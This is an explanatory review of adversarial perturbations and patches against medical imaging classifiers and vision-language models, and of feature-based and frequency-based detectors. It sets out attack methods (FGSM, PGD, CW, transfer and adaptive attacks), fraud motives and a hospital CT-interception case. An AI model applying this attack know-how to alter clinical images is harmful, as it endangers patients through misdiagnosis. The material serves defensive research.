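# Detecting adversarial perturbations and patches in medical images

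## What adversarial medical images are and how detectors are judged

An adversarial medical image is a scan or clinical photograph that someone has altered so that an AI model gives a wrong answer about it. The alteration is usually an adversarial perturbation or an adversarial patch. A perturbation is a small change spread over the whole image, normally too faint for a clinician to notice. A patch is a strong change to a small area, which a clinician may well see without knowing what it does. In both cases the attacker computes the change using the target model or a substitute for it, and the anatomy in the image stays the same.

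Researchers first found the effect in photographs of everyday objects, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. A detector decides, before or alongside the model, whether an image has been attacked. The model may be a classifier, which picks one diagnosis from a fixed list, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and answers in text.

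### The path of a chest X-ray

Suppose a hospital X-rays a patient's chest to look for a collapsed lung. The machine saves the image in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and sends it over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that stores scans and passes them to radiologists. Before an AI model examines the X-ray, software fetches the file and preprocesses it. A "window and level" setting maps the measured intensities to visible greys, and resizing and compression often follow (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoDA*). Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels in their tests of medical classifiers (*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*).

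In a VLM, the image encoder turns the pixels of the preprocessed X-ray into features. The language part combines these features with the typed question ("Is there a pneumothorax?") and produces a written answer. The numbers that a network computes in its inner layers are called its deep features.

An attacker can alter a medical image at almost any point from its capture to its analysis by a model. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks a patch on the camera lens, which compromises every image at capture. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) manipulated scans after capture. In a covert security test, they connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and used it to intercept and alter the scans. They also found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers reachable from the internet. Malicious software on the machine that runs the model could alter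 the image even later.

The earlier the attacker acts, the more processing the alteration has to survive, but alterations can survive considerable processing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

A detector can examine the preprocessed pixels just before they enter the image encoder, or it can examine the encoder's deep features. Its position matters because a detector that checks the archived file cannot detect changes made afterwards.

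### Perturbations and patches

Attackers keep a perturbation faint by limiting the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any single pixel may change. If x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by up to one level. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this budget does not limit how many pixels change. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), chest X-rays were altered with a budget of ε = 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale, or a little over five grey levels. They looked identical to the originals on visual inspection, but the model misdiagnosed them.

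Such faint changes work because they add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a model that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the total grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so with an average weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by one grey level (1/255) shifts the total by about 2, although each pixel contributes almost nothing. Random noise of the same strength shifts the total far less because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like simple sums for the method to work on them too.

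Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each pixel's gradient.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, limits the total change to any pixel to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same, usually from a random starting point within ε of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat PGD as the strongest attack of this gradient-based kind in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) solves an optimisation problem, originally to find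 the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Ma and colleagues used a version with a fixed ε.

They ran all four attacks on a classifier that separates X-rays showing a collapsed lung from X-rays with no finding:

| Attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.3/255 | Accuracy at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 93.99% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 1.90% |
| BIM | 1.60% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.00% |
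| CW | 0.49% | 0.00% |

A budget of 0.3/255 is less than one grey level. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round most of that change away, so an attack this faint has to be applied after the software has converted the pixels to decimals. Ma and colleagues add that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. Those attacks had to produce one chosen answer out of a thousand, which is harder than flipping a yes-or-no diagnosis, so the gap between medical and everyday images is probably smaller than it looks.

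In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker replaces a small area of the image with a pattern that determines the model's answer, and no such budget limits how much the pixels in that area can change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Adversarial Patch*. They optimised each patch over many images, positions and rotations so that one printed sticker would work in new scenes.

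### What attackers know and what they want

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. The accuracies in the table come from white-box attacks. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters. The attacker either queries the model with many variants of an image and keeps the ones that worsen its predictions, or computes the attack on another model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial image to fool several models.

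Finlayson and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it is computed on a separately trained model and transferred to the target. White-box PGD cut the accuracy of their chest X-ray classifier to 0%, while the transferred attack cut it to 15.1%. On skin images, the transferred attack cut accuracy to 37.9%. The substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker, but this is realistic in medicine, where developers tend to adapt the same few public networks.

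In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a change to the image that both makes the model give the wrong answer and evades the detector. White-box access to the model does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Ma and colleagues used full access to the classifier's parameters to create their attacks, but they aimed only to mislead the classifier and tested the detectors on the attacks afterwards.

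Finlayson and colleagues describe mostly financial motives for attacks. A dermatologist who earns a fee per procedure could alter skin images so that an insurer's AI system approves unnecessary surgery. A company could bias the tumour measurements in its own drug trial, and an insurer could make mild diabetic eye disease look healthy to the model to avoid paying for treatment. Mirsky and colleagues add sabotage of research, ransom and attacks on political candidates. These scenarios are all hypothetical. In several of them, the attacker is the party that submits the image, so there is no break-in for a security team to discover. An attacker who alters only borderline cases is also unlikely to be caught by a second reader, because specialists disagree about those cases.

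### Forged scans are a different problem

Mirsky and colleagues built an attack that changes what the image shows. Their software cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional CT scan, uses a generative network to fill it with a tumour or healthy tissue, and pastes it back. Three radiologists read 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an injected tumour and judged 94% of those whose tumour the software had removed to be healthy. Even after the researchers told them about the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second.

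Other forgeries are entirely synthetic. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, neither radiologists nor multimodal language models can easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones. Healthcare in Europe reports that 41% of the radiologists noticed generated images without prompting. Once they knew that the set contained some, they sorted real from synthetic with 75% accuracy on average.

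Adversarial images differ from forged scans. A forged scan shows false anatomy, such as an added tumour, and a model that reports the tumour has described the image correctly. With an adversarial perturbation or patch, the anatomy is genuine but the model's answer is wrong. The terms overlap because Mirsky and colleagues also call their forgery an adversarial attack on the lung-cancer screening model that it misled. A forgery detector has to find signs of editing or synthesis, while a detector of adversarial changes has to find a pattern that disturbs a model, so success at one task is not evidence of success at the other.

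### How researchers score a detector

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as classifying an image as either clean or attacked. Many detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of known clean images, and flag every image that scores above a chosen threshold.

Take ten chest X-rays. The five clean ones score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and the five attacked ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

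| Threshold | Attacked images flagged | True-positive rate | Clean images flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. For example, five attacked and five clean images make 25 pairs of one attacked and one clean image. If the attacked image scores higher in 22 of them, the AUC is 88%. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUC of 50%.

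Researchers like the AUC because it lets them compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold. But a hospital has to choose a threshold, and probably a strict one, since false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. If the hospital in the example tolerates no false alarms, its detector misses two in five attacks despite having an AUC of 88%.

Accuracy can be even more misleading. The chest X-ray classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked correctly diagnosed 93.99% of clean images, but its diagnostic AUC was only 61.25%, most likely because X-rays with no finding far outnumbered the rest.

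### The case for detection and the disputes about it

Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors using deep features separated attacked from clean medical images with AUCs above 98% on all three types of image they tried. Detection is also practical because a hospital can add a detector without retraining the diagnostic model. Dong and colleagues note that the approach suits any imaging task because it works on the input.

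A flagged image still needs a diagnosis, and some researchers prefer to prevent tampering or make the model withstand it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every image at capture, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trains a medical VLM on attacked images so that it still answers correctly when given one.

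How far detectors can be relied on depends on three unresolved questions. The first is whether an attacker who knows the detector can defeat both it and the model. The AUCs above 98% don't settle this because they come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. The second is whether detectors can tell attacks from ordinary clinical variation. Chen and colleagues stress that uneven exposure, display settings, resizing and compression all shift an image's statistics while leaving it readable. A detector might therefore mistake an image from an unfamiliar scanner for an attack, or miss an attack that imitates such an image. The third is whether detection methods will work for VLMs, which Pramana and colleagues describe as severely vulnerable. Ma and colleagues fitted their detectors to classifiers that choose between two diagnoses, and the same signals may not appear in the image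 encoder of a model that answers open questions in prose.

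## Detecting attacks from statistics of a network's internal features

A classifier computes its answer from the deep features in its last layers, so an attacker who wants a different answer has to change those features, however little the pixels change. To make a model classify a healthy retina as diseased, the attacker only has to move the image's features across the boundary between the two diagnoses, which can leave them far from the features of real diseased retinas. A detector can therefore record where the features of known clean images lie and flag any image whose features lie elsewhere.

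In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that the features of natural images fill only a thin region of the values a network could produce, and that an attack pushes an image's features outside this region. Nobody has proved this in general, but the evidence for medical classifiers is unusually strong. Under standard attacks, several quite different measures of whether features lie outside this region separate attacked from clean images almost perfectly.

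### Kernel density

Kernel density measures how many clean images have features close to those of the image under test. If the model assigns image x to class t, then

KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ

Xₜ is the set of clean training images of class t, and |Xₜ| is their number. z(x) stands for the features of x in the last hidden layer, and ‖…‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of features. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, and one at distance 3 contributes exp(−9), or about 0.0001. An image with many close neighbours gets a high density, and an isolated one gets a density near zero. Low density is the warning sign, so Feinman and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the density as the anomaly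 score. (Ma and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant images the most weight.)

The density score compares an image's features with those of real images in the class the model predicts, which under attack is the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few handwritten digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the correct class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed. An attacked image therefore moves towards the wrong class, and the score detects it only if its features fall outside the region where that class's real images are dense.

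The bandwidth also needs care. If it is too small, even clean images look isolated, and if it is too large, everything blurs together.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as the search radius around an image increases. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵐ in m dimensions, so the growth rate gives an estimate of the dimension around the image.

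Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a study with the same lead author as the later medical one, estimate it from the distances to the k nearest clean images:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₖ is the distance to the farthest of the k. Suppose an image has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4. Dividing by 4 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the LID is 1/0.69, or about 1.4. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4 instead, the logarithms are −0.29, −0.13 and 0, the average is −0.14, and the LID is about 7.1. A high LID means that an image's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, with none especially close.

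Attacked images should have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attacker can change every pixel, and so can move an image in directions along which clean images hardly vary. The attacked image's neighbours then tend to come from several different groups. LID can also detect attacks that kernel density misses. In an illustration by Ma, Li and colleagues, an attacked point and a normal one have the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19), but their LIDs are about 4.36 and 1.53, respectively.

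In practice, they compute one LID score per layer, comparing each image with a random batch of 100 clean ones. Logistic regression then combines the scores s₁ to s_L from the L layers into a probability of attack:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L)))

To fit the weights w and the constant b, the defender needs examples of attacked images as well as clean ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all features alike, although some vary a great deal between clean images and others barely change. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix S, a table of how much the features vary and how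 they vary together. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the centre is then a²/4 + b²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. They differ because a shift of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second.

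Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found evidence that this weighting matters. Using 50,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet and 4,000 attacked ones, they ranked the directions in feature space by how much the clean images varied along them. Attacked and clean images overlapped along the two most variable directions, but attacked images lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the average along some of the least variable ones. An offset of 10 standard deviations in one such direction adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but may add almost nothing to the straight-line distance.

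Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers and combine the results with logistic regression. Before scoring, they alter the image slightly to bring its features closer to the nearest class.

### A classifier trained on the features

The simplest approach skips the geometry. The defender collects the deep features of clean and attacked images and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each put a series of yes-or-no questions to the features ("is feature 17 above 0.4?"). The anomaly score is the share of trees that vote "attacked":

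s(x) = (1/T) · Σ hⱼ(z(x)), summed over j = 1 to T

T is the number of trees, and hⱼ is 1 if tree j votes "attacked" and 0 otherwise.

They also tried quantising the features, or rounding each to one of a few levels, before training. The idea comes from the SafetyNet detector. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that rounding forces an attacker to solve a discrete problem, where following a gradient no longer works. The classifier in this version is a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between two groups of points.

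### Results on medical images

In 2019, Ma and colleagues ran the main medical test of all these detectors except Mahalanobis distance. Besides the collapsed-lung classifier, they trained one to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral in retinal photographs, and another to distinguish malignant from benign skin images. All three used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, with its top replaced by a layer of 128 features and a two-way output.

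| Images | Used to train the classifier | Used to train the detectors | Used to test the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 75,397 | 8,515 | 2,129 |
| Chest X-ray | 53,219 | 6,706 | 1,677 |
| Skin | 18,438 | 426 | 107 |

They then attacked the images with white-box FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW, trained a separate detector for each attack, and tested it on new images altered by the same attack. The detectors' AUCs, in per cent, were:

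| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Retina | LID | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| Retina | Deep features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Retina | Quantised features | 98.87 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
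| Chest X-ray | Deep features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | Quantised features | 87.63 | 96.35 | 92.07 | 99.16 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Skin | LID | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |
| Skin | Deep features | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
| Skin | Quantised features | 86.53 | 89.27 | 95.45 | 93.92 |

Kernel density stayed above 99% throughout, and the random forest on deep features stayed above 98%. LID's results varied much more. It did worst against FGSM on all three types of image, reaching only 64.83% on skin images.

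Ma and colleagues contrast these results with those on everyday photographs, where they report that the same kinds of detector often score below 80% against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. Ma, Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, support the contrast for FGSM, against which kernel density had an AUC of 64.92%. Against BIM, kernel density scored 68.38% when the attack stopped as soon as the model misclassified the image, but 98.70% when it ran for a fixed number of steps. The medical study also ran BIM for a fixed number of steps, so 98.70% is the fairer comparison, and it leaves almost no gap between medical images and photographs.

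LID doesn't fit the contrast, because its AUC against FGSM was higher on CIFAR-10 (82.38%) than on chest X-rays or skin images. The tests on everyday photographs were also harder in one respect, because they included images with random noise that the detector had to classify as clean.

Kernel density is less dependable on everyday photographs in other ways too. Feinman and colleagues found that one version of the CW attack lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, instead looked for the closest adversarial version of each image, which had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. In the medical results, by contrast, kernel density separated every CW attack from the clean images.

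Yao, He and colleagues (2020) got similar results on medical images in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They used 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays, this time of pneumonia, and attacked a ResNet-50 with BIM, PGD and CW at a budget of 1/256. Kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance, an SVM and a small neural network trained on the features all scored between 98.8% and 100%. LID did far better than in the earlier study, but the team left out FGSM, the attack on which LID had done worst.

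The chest X-ray classifier in the first test had a low diagnostic AUC, so its features might have been unusual. Yao and colleagues resolved this concern in the second test by using classifiers with diagnostic AUCs of 97.0% and 99.5%. The attacks were just as easy to detect.

Another score, which measures how much the model's answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, had an AUC of only 49.2% to 61.9% against BIM and PGD. Attacks that push an image well past the decision boundary can make the model more certain about that image than about clean ones, so uncertainty isn't a reliable way to detect them.

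### Limits of these tests

The skin test set contained only 107 images, and Ma and colleagues attacked only those that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. At the classifier's overall accuracy of 87.62%, that leaves about 94. A detector that raised no false alarms on 94 clean images could still have an underlying false-positive rate of about 3%. Ma and colleagues also don't report the perturbation budget used in the detection tests, so it isn't clear how the AUCs would change for fainter attacks.

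Yao and colleagues discarded the images that the model misdiagnosed altogether. This is reasonable when choosing which images to attack, since an attacker gains little by altering an image that the model already gets wrong. But in a hospital, a detector would also receive clean images that the model misdiagnoses, and these are probably the most likely to have odd features. The false-positive rate would then be higher than in the tests, even without images from unfamiliar scanners.

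The weakest part of the 2019 study is its transfer test, which checked whether a detector trained on one attack would catch others. Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD scored 100% against all the other attacks on all three types of image. (These detectors used quantised features according to the text, but unquantised features according to the table.) However, the researchers trained and tested on the same images, changing only the attack, and a random forest can memorise the clean images it has seen. On skin images, a deep-feature detector trained on PGD scored 100% against FGSM, while one trained on FGSM and tested on new images had scored 98.65%. A detector should not do better against an unfamiliar attack than against the one it was trained on, so reusing the images probably inflated the result.

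Ma, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner version on CIFAR-10, with separate images for training and testing. Their LID detector, trained on FGSM, was still useful but far from perfect against four other attacks, scoring between 82.30% and 93.32%.

All the AUCs so far come from white-box attacks. The signal can weaken when the attack is transferred from another network. Yao and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs, with a budget of 4/256 and an attacker who knew only the target's architecture. When the target was a ResNet-50, every score stayed above 92%. When it was VGG-16, an older design, only the small neural network stayed high, with an AUC of 95.2%. The AUC was 89.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 81.5% for LID, 72.3% for kernel density and 48.1% for the SVM, which is no better than guessing. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found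 LID ineffective against transferred attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

All of these scores also fall sharply under adaptive attacks.

### Why attacked medical images become outliers

Ma and colleagues attribute the outliers partly to the simplicity of medical image features. They mapped the average activity of a deep layer of ResNet-50 and found that it was high across a large part of the map for everyday photographs, but usually only in a small region for medical images. Even a slight disturbance outside that region therefore stood out. They also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the network's prediction. In a photograph of a cat, an attack shifted the most influential area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, attacks shifted it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. These maps cover only a handful of images,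 so they illustrate the explanation but do little to test it.

The size of the networks may also contribute. ResNet-50 was built to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and a two-way diagnosis needs much less capacity. Ma and colleagues argue that the spare capacity makes the loss rise very steeply around each medical image, so tiny changes to the pixels have large effects. They use this mainly to explain why medical models are easy to fool, but it also matters for detection, because an attack that moves the features a long way is easier to spot.

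Yao and colleagues measured how much an attack can change a network's internal features. They changed the goal of BIM from causing a wrong diagnosis to raising the average activity of a chosen layer as much as possible, with a budget of 1/256. In a late layer of ResNet-50, average activity on retinal photographs rose more than fivefold, from 0.375 to 2.048. On CIFAR-10 it rose about 40%, from 0.190 to 0.264. Image size may explain part of this difference, because CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves an attacker far fewer pixels to change.

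Their main contribution is an argument about direction. In a network with two diagnoses, numbered 0 and 1, the last layer computes a score for each by multiplying every feature zᵢ by a weight and adding up the results:

l₀ = Σ wᵢ₀zᵢ + b₀  and  l₁ = Σ wᵢ₁zᵢ + b₁

The network then converts the two scores into probabilities p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1. Suppose the correct diagnosis is 1. The usual loss is L = −ln p₁, and its gradient with respect to feature i is

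∂L/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

An attacker who raises the loss pushes each feature in the direction this formula gives. The weights don't change during the attack. Only the factor (1 − p₁) changes, and it is the same for every feature, so it affects the length of the push but not its direction.

For example, suppose the differences wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁ for two features are 0.8 and −0.6. At the start of the attack, when the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the push is (0.08, −0.06). When that probability has fallen to 0.2, the push is (0.64, −0.48), which is eight times as long but points the same way. The pushes therefore add up over 40 steps and move the features into a region where clean images rarely lie.

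An attack pushes every image whose correct diagnosis is 1 in the same direction, and every image whose correct diagnosis is 0 in the opposite direction. A classifier trained on deep features therefore has only two simple patterns to learn. This would also explain why a detector trained on one attack can catch another, since FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the same gradient.

The formula describes the direction in which an attack pushes the features, but an attacker can only change pixels, and the network layers in between may alter that direction. Yao and colleagues therefore compared the actual changes in the features with the weight differences and found them similar. The features also moved in similar directions across different attacks and different steps of BIM.

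Shifting an image's features in a fixed direction doesn't by itself make the image an outlier, because real images of the other diagnosis also lie across the decision boundary. The attacked image stands out only if its features lie beyond those of the real images or to one side of them. An attack that stops at the boundary produces a weaker signal, which fits the CIFAR-10 results for BIM.

The argument also assumes that the model chooses between only two diagnoses. With more, the push combines the weights of all the wrong answers in proportions that shift as their probabilities change, so its direction can change during the attack. Most of the medical evidence comes from two-way classifiers, and it provides little information about models with many possible answers or no fixed set of answers. Dong and colleagues report that few researchers have tried to detect attacks on segmentation models,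 which outline organs or tumours instead of naming a disease.

### Newer detectors

Several later detectors try to work without examples of attacks. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, argue that a detector trained on known attacks is limited to similar ones. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped distributions, to the network's features for 4,000 clean retinal scans in four diagnostic classes, and flagged any scan whose features were improbable under that mixture. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged images that are real attacks as the threshold varies. With an ordinary network, the average area was 0.852, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

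The detector's practical benefit was small. For every 1,000 clean scans and their 1,000 attacked versions, the system made about 965 errors without the detector and 892 with it, counting each wrongly rejected clean scan as an error. The detector scored higher, at 0.973, when the researchers had also trained the network to resist attacks, but only 136 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded against that network even without the detector.

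Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Securing IoT Vision Systems*, also fit their detector only on clean images, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack is coming. They combine two scores. One compares the average and spread of each feature channel with a typical profile for the predicted class. The other applies Mahalanobis distance to a longer list of statistics, including measures of how lopsided the features' distribution is. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached an AUC of 99.4% against attacks produced by a generative network, and over 95% against FGSM and PGD. However, the generative attacks had budgets of 0.05 to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 13 to 77 grey levels. Medical attacks can succeed with less than one grey level, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would detect them.

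Mu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, still train their detector on attacked images, but it compares each test image with a random clean training image that has the same predicted label. A small network predicts whether the two sets of features belong together. If a model labels an attacked image of a parrot "zebra", the image's features still carry traces of the parrot and don't match those of a real zebra.

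They trained this detector only on BIM at a budget of 4/255 and tested it on ImageNet photographs against four attacks at three strengths. With ResNet-50, its accuracy was between 97.0% and 99.8%, compared with 71.0% to 74.7% for Mahalanobis distance, so it works much better on attacks it wasn't trained on. With Inception V3, its accuracy was as low as 89.4%. The researchers expect it to have difficulty with fainter perturbations, and even their weakest attack was at least four times as strong as a medical attack needs to be.

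LID and Mahalanobis distance remain common baselines. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a new feature-based method with both, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance as a baseline.

The most recent medical comparison favours a method that doesn't examine deep features. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add faint random noise to an image and measure how far the model's prediction moves. The noise hardly affects the prediction for a clean image, but it disrupts a carefully computed perturbation, so the prediction moves back towards the correct diagnosis. They tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. The method detected an average of 94.8% of the attacks that had changed the diagnosis,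 with a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

The researchers report that Mahalanobis distance did well against standard white-box attacks but was less accurate than the noise test on every network and raised more false alarms. They give no figures for Mahalanobis distance, so the size of the gap is unknown. The attack design may also have favored the noise test, because the researchers stopped each iterative attack as soon as the diagnosis flipped. This left the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back, while Mahalanobis distance works best when an attack moves the features much further. Hospitals might benefit from running both tests, since each seems strongest where the other is weak, but the study didn't try the combination.

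Every detector that scores deep features is also tied to one version of one model. In *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, Mu and colleagues had to retrain their detector for each new network. Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, warn that updating a model can shift its features enough that a detector fitted to the old ones quickly fails. When a hospital updates its diagnostic model, it would also have to refit the detector on clean images and choose a new threshold.

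## Detecting attacks from an image's frequency spectrum

An image's frequency spectrum describes how much of its variation is slow, like the gradual change of brightness across a lung in an X-ray, and how much is rapid, like the fine grain of noise in the same X-ray. A detector can compute the spectrum from the pixels alone, so a hospital that updated its diagnostic model might not have to refit the detector.

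Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) make the basic case for this approach in *SpectralDefense*. A perturbation looks random in the pixels and differs from image to image, but the same attack tends to change the same frequencies in all of them. Anatomy also helps the detector because large, smooth structures put most of an image's energy into low frequencies. A faint addition to the nearly empty high frequencies can therefore stand out in the spectrum even if it is invisible in the pixels.

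### The Fourier transform

The two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. For an image f that is W pixels wide and H pixels high, the coefficient of the wave that completes u cycles across the image and v cycles down it is

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H)), summed over all pixels (x, y)

Each coefficient is a complex number with a real part, Re, and an imaginary part, Im. Its magnitude, |F| = √(Re² + Im²), gives the strength of the wave. Its phase, the angle whose tangent is Im/Re, gives the position of the wave's peaks. The power spectrum lists |F|² for every wave.

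The one-dimensional transform of a row of four pixels, all with a grey level of 100, gives four coefficients. F(0) is the sum of the pixels, 400, and the others are zero because the row doesn't vary. F(1) stands for a wave with one cycle across the row, and F(2) for a wave with two cycles, the fastest variation that four pixels can hold. F(3) mirrors F(1) and always has the same magnitude.

An attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level might add either of these patterns:

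| Pattern added | Power at F(1) | Power at F(2) | Power at F(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Both patterns add 16 units of power. The alternating pattern puts all of it into the highest frequency, and the slow pattern puts all of it into the lowest frequency above zero.

Anatomy already contributes heavily to an image's low frequencies. A row that crosses from bright to dark tissue might have grey levels of 120, 120, 80 and 80, which give F(1) a magnitude of 56.6 and F(2) a magnitude of 0. The slow pattern raises F(1) to 59.4, but slightly stronger contrast in another patient would do the same. The alternating pattern raises F(2) from 0 to 4, which stronger contrast would not do. A detector that flags unusual high frequencies would catch the alternating pattern and miss the slow one.

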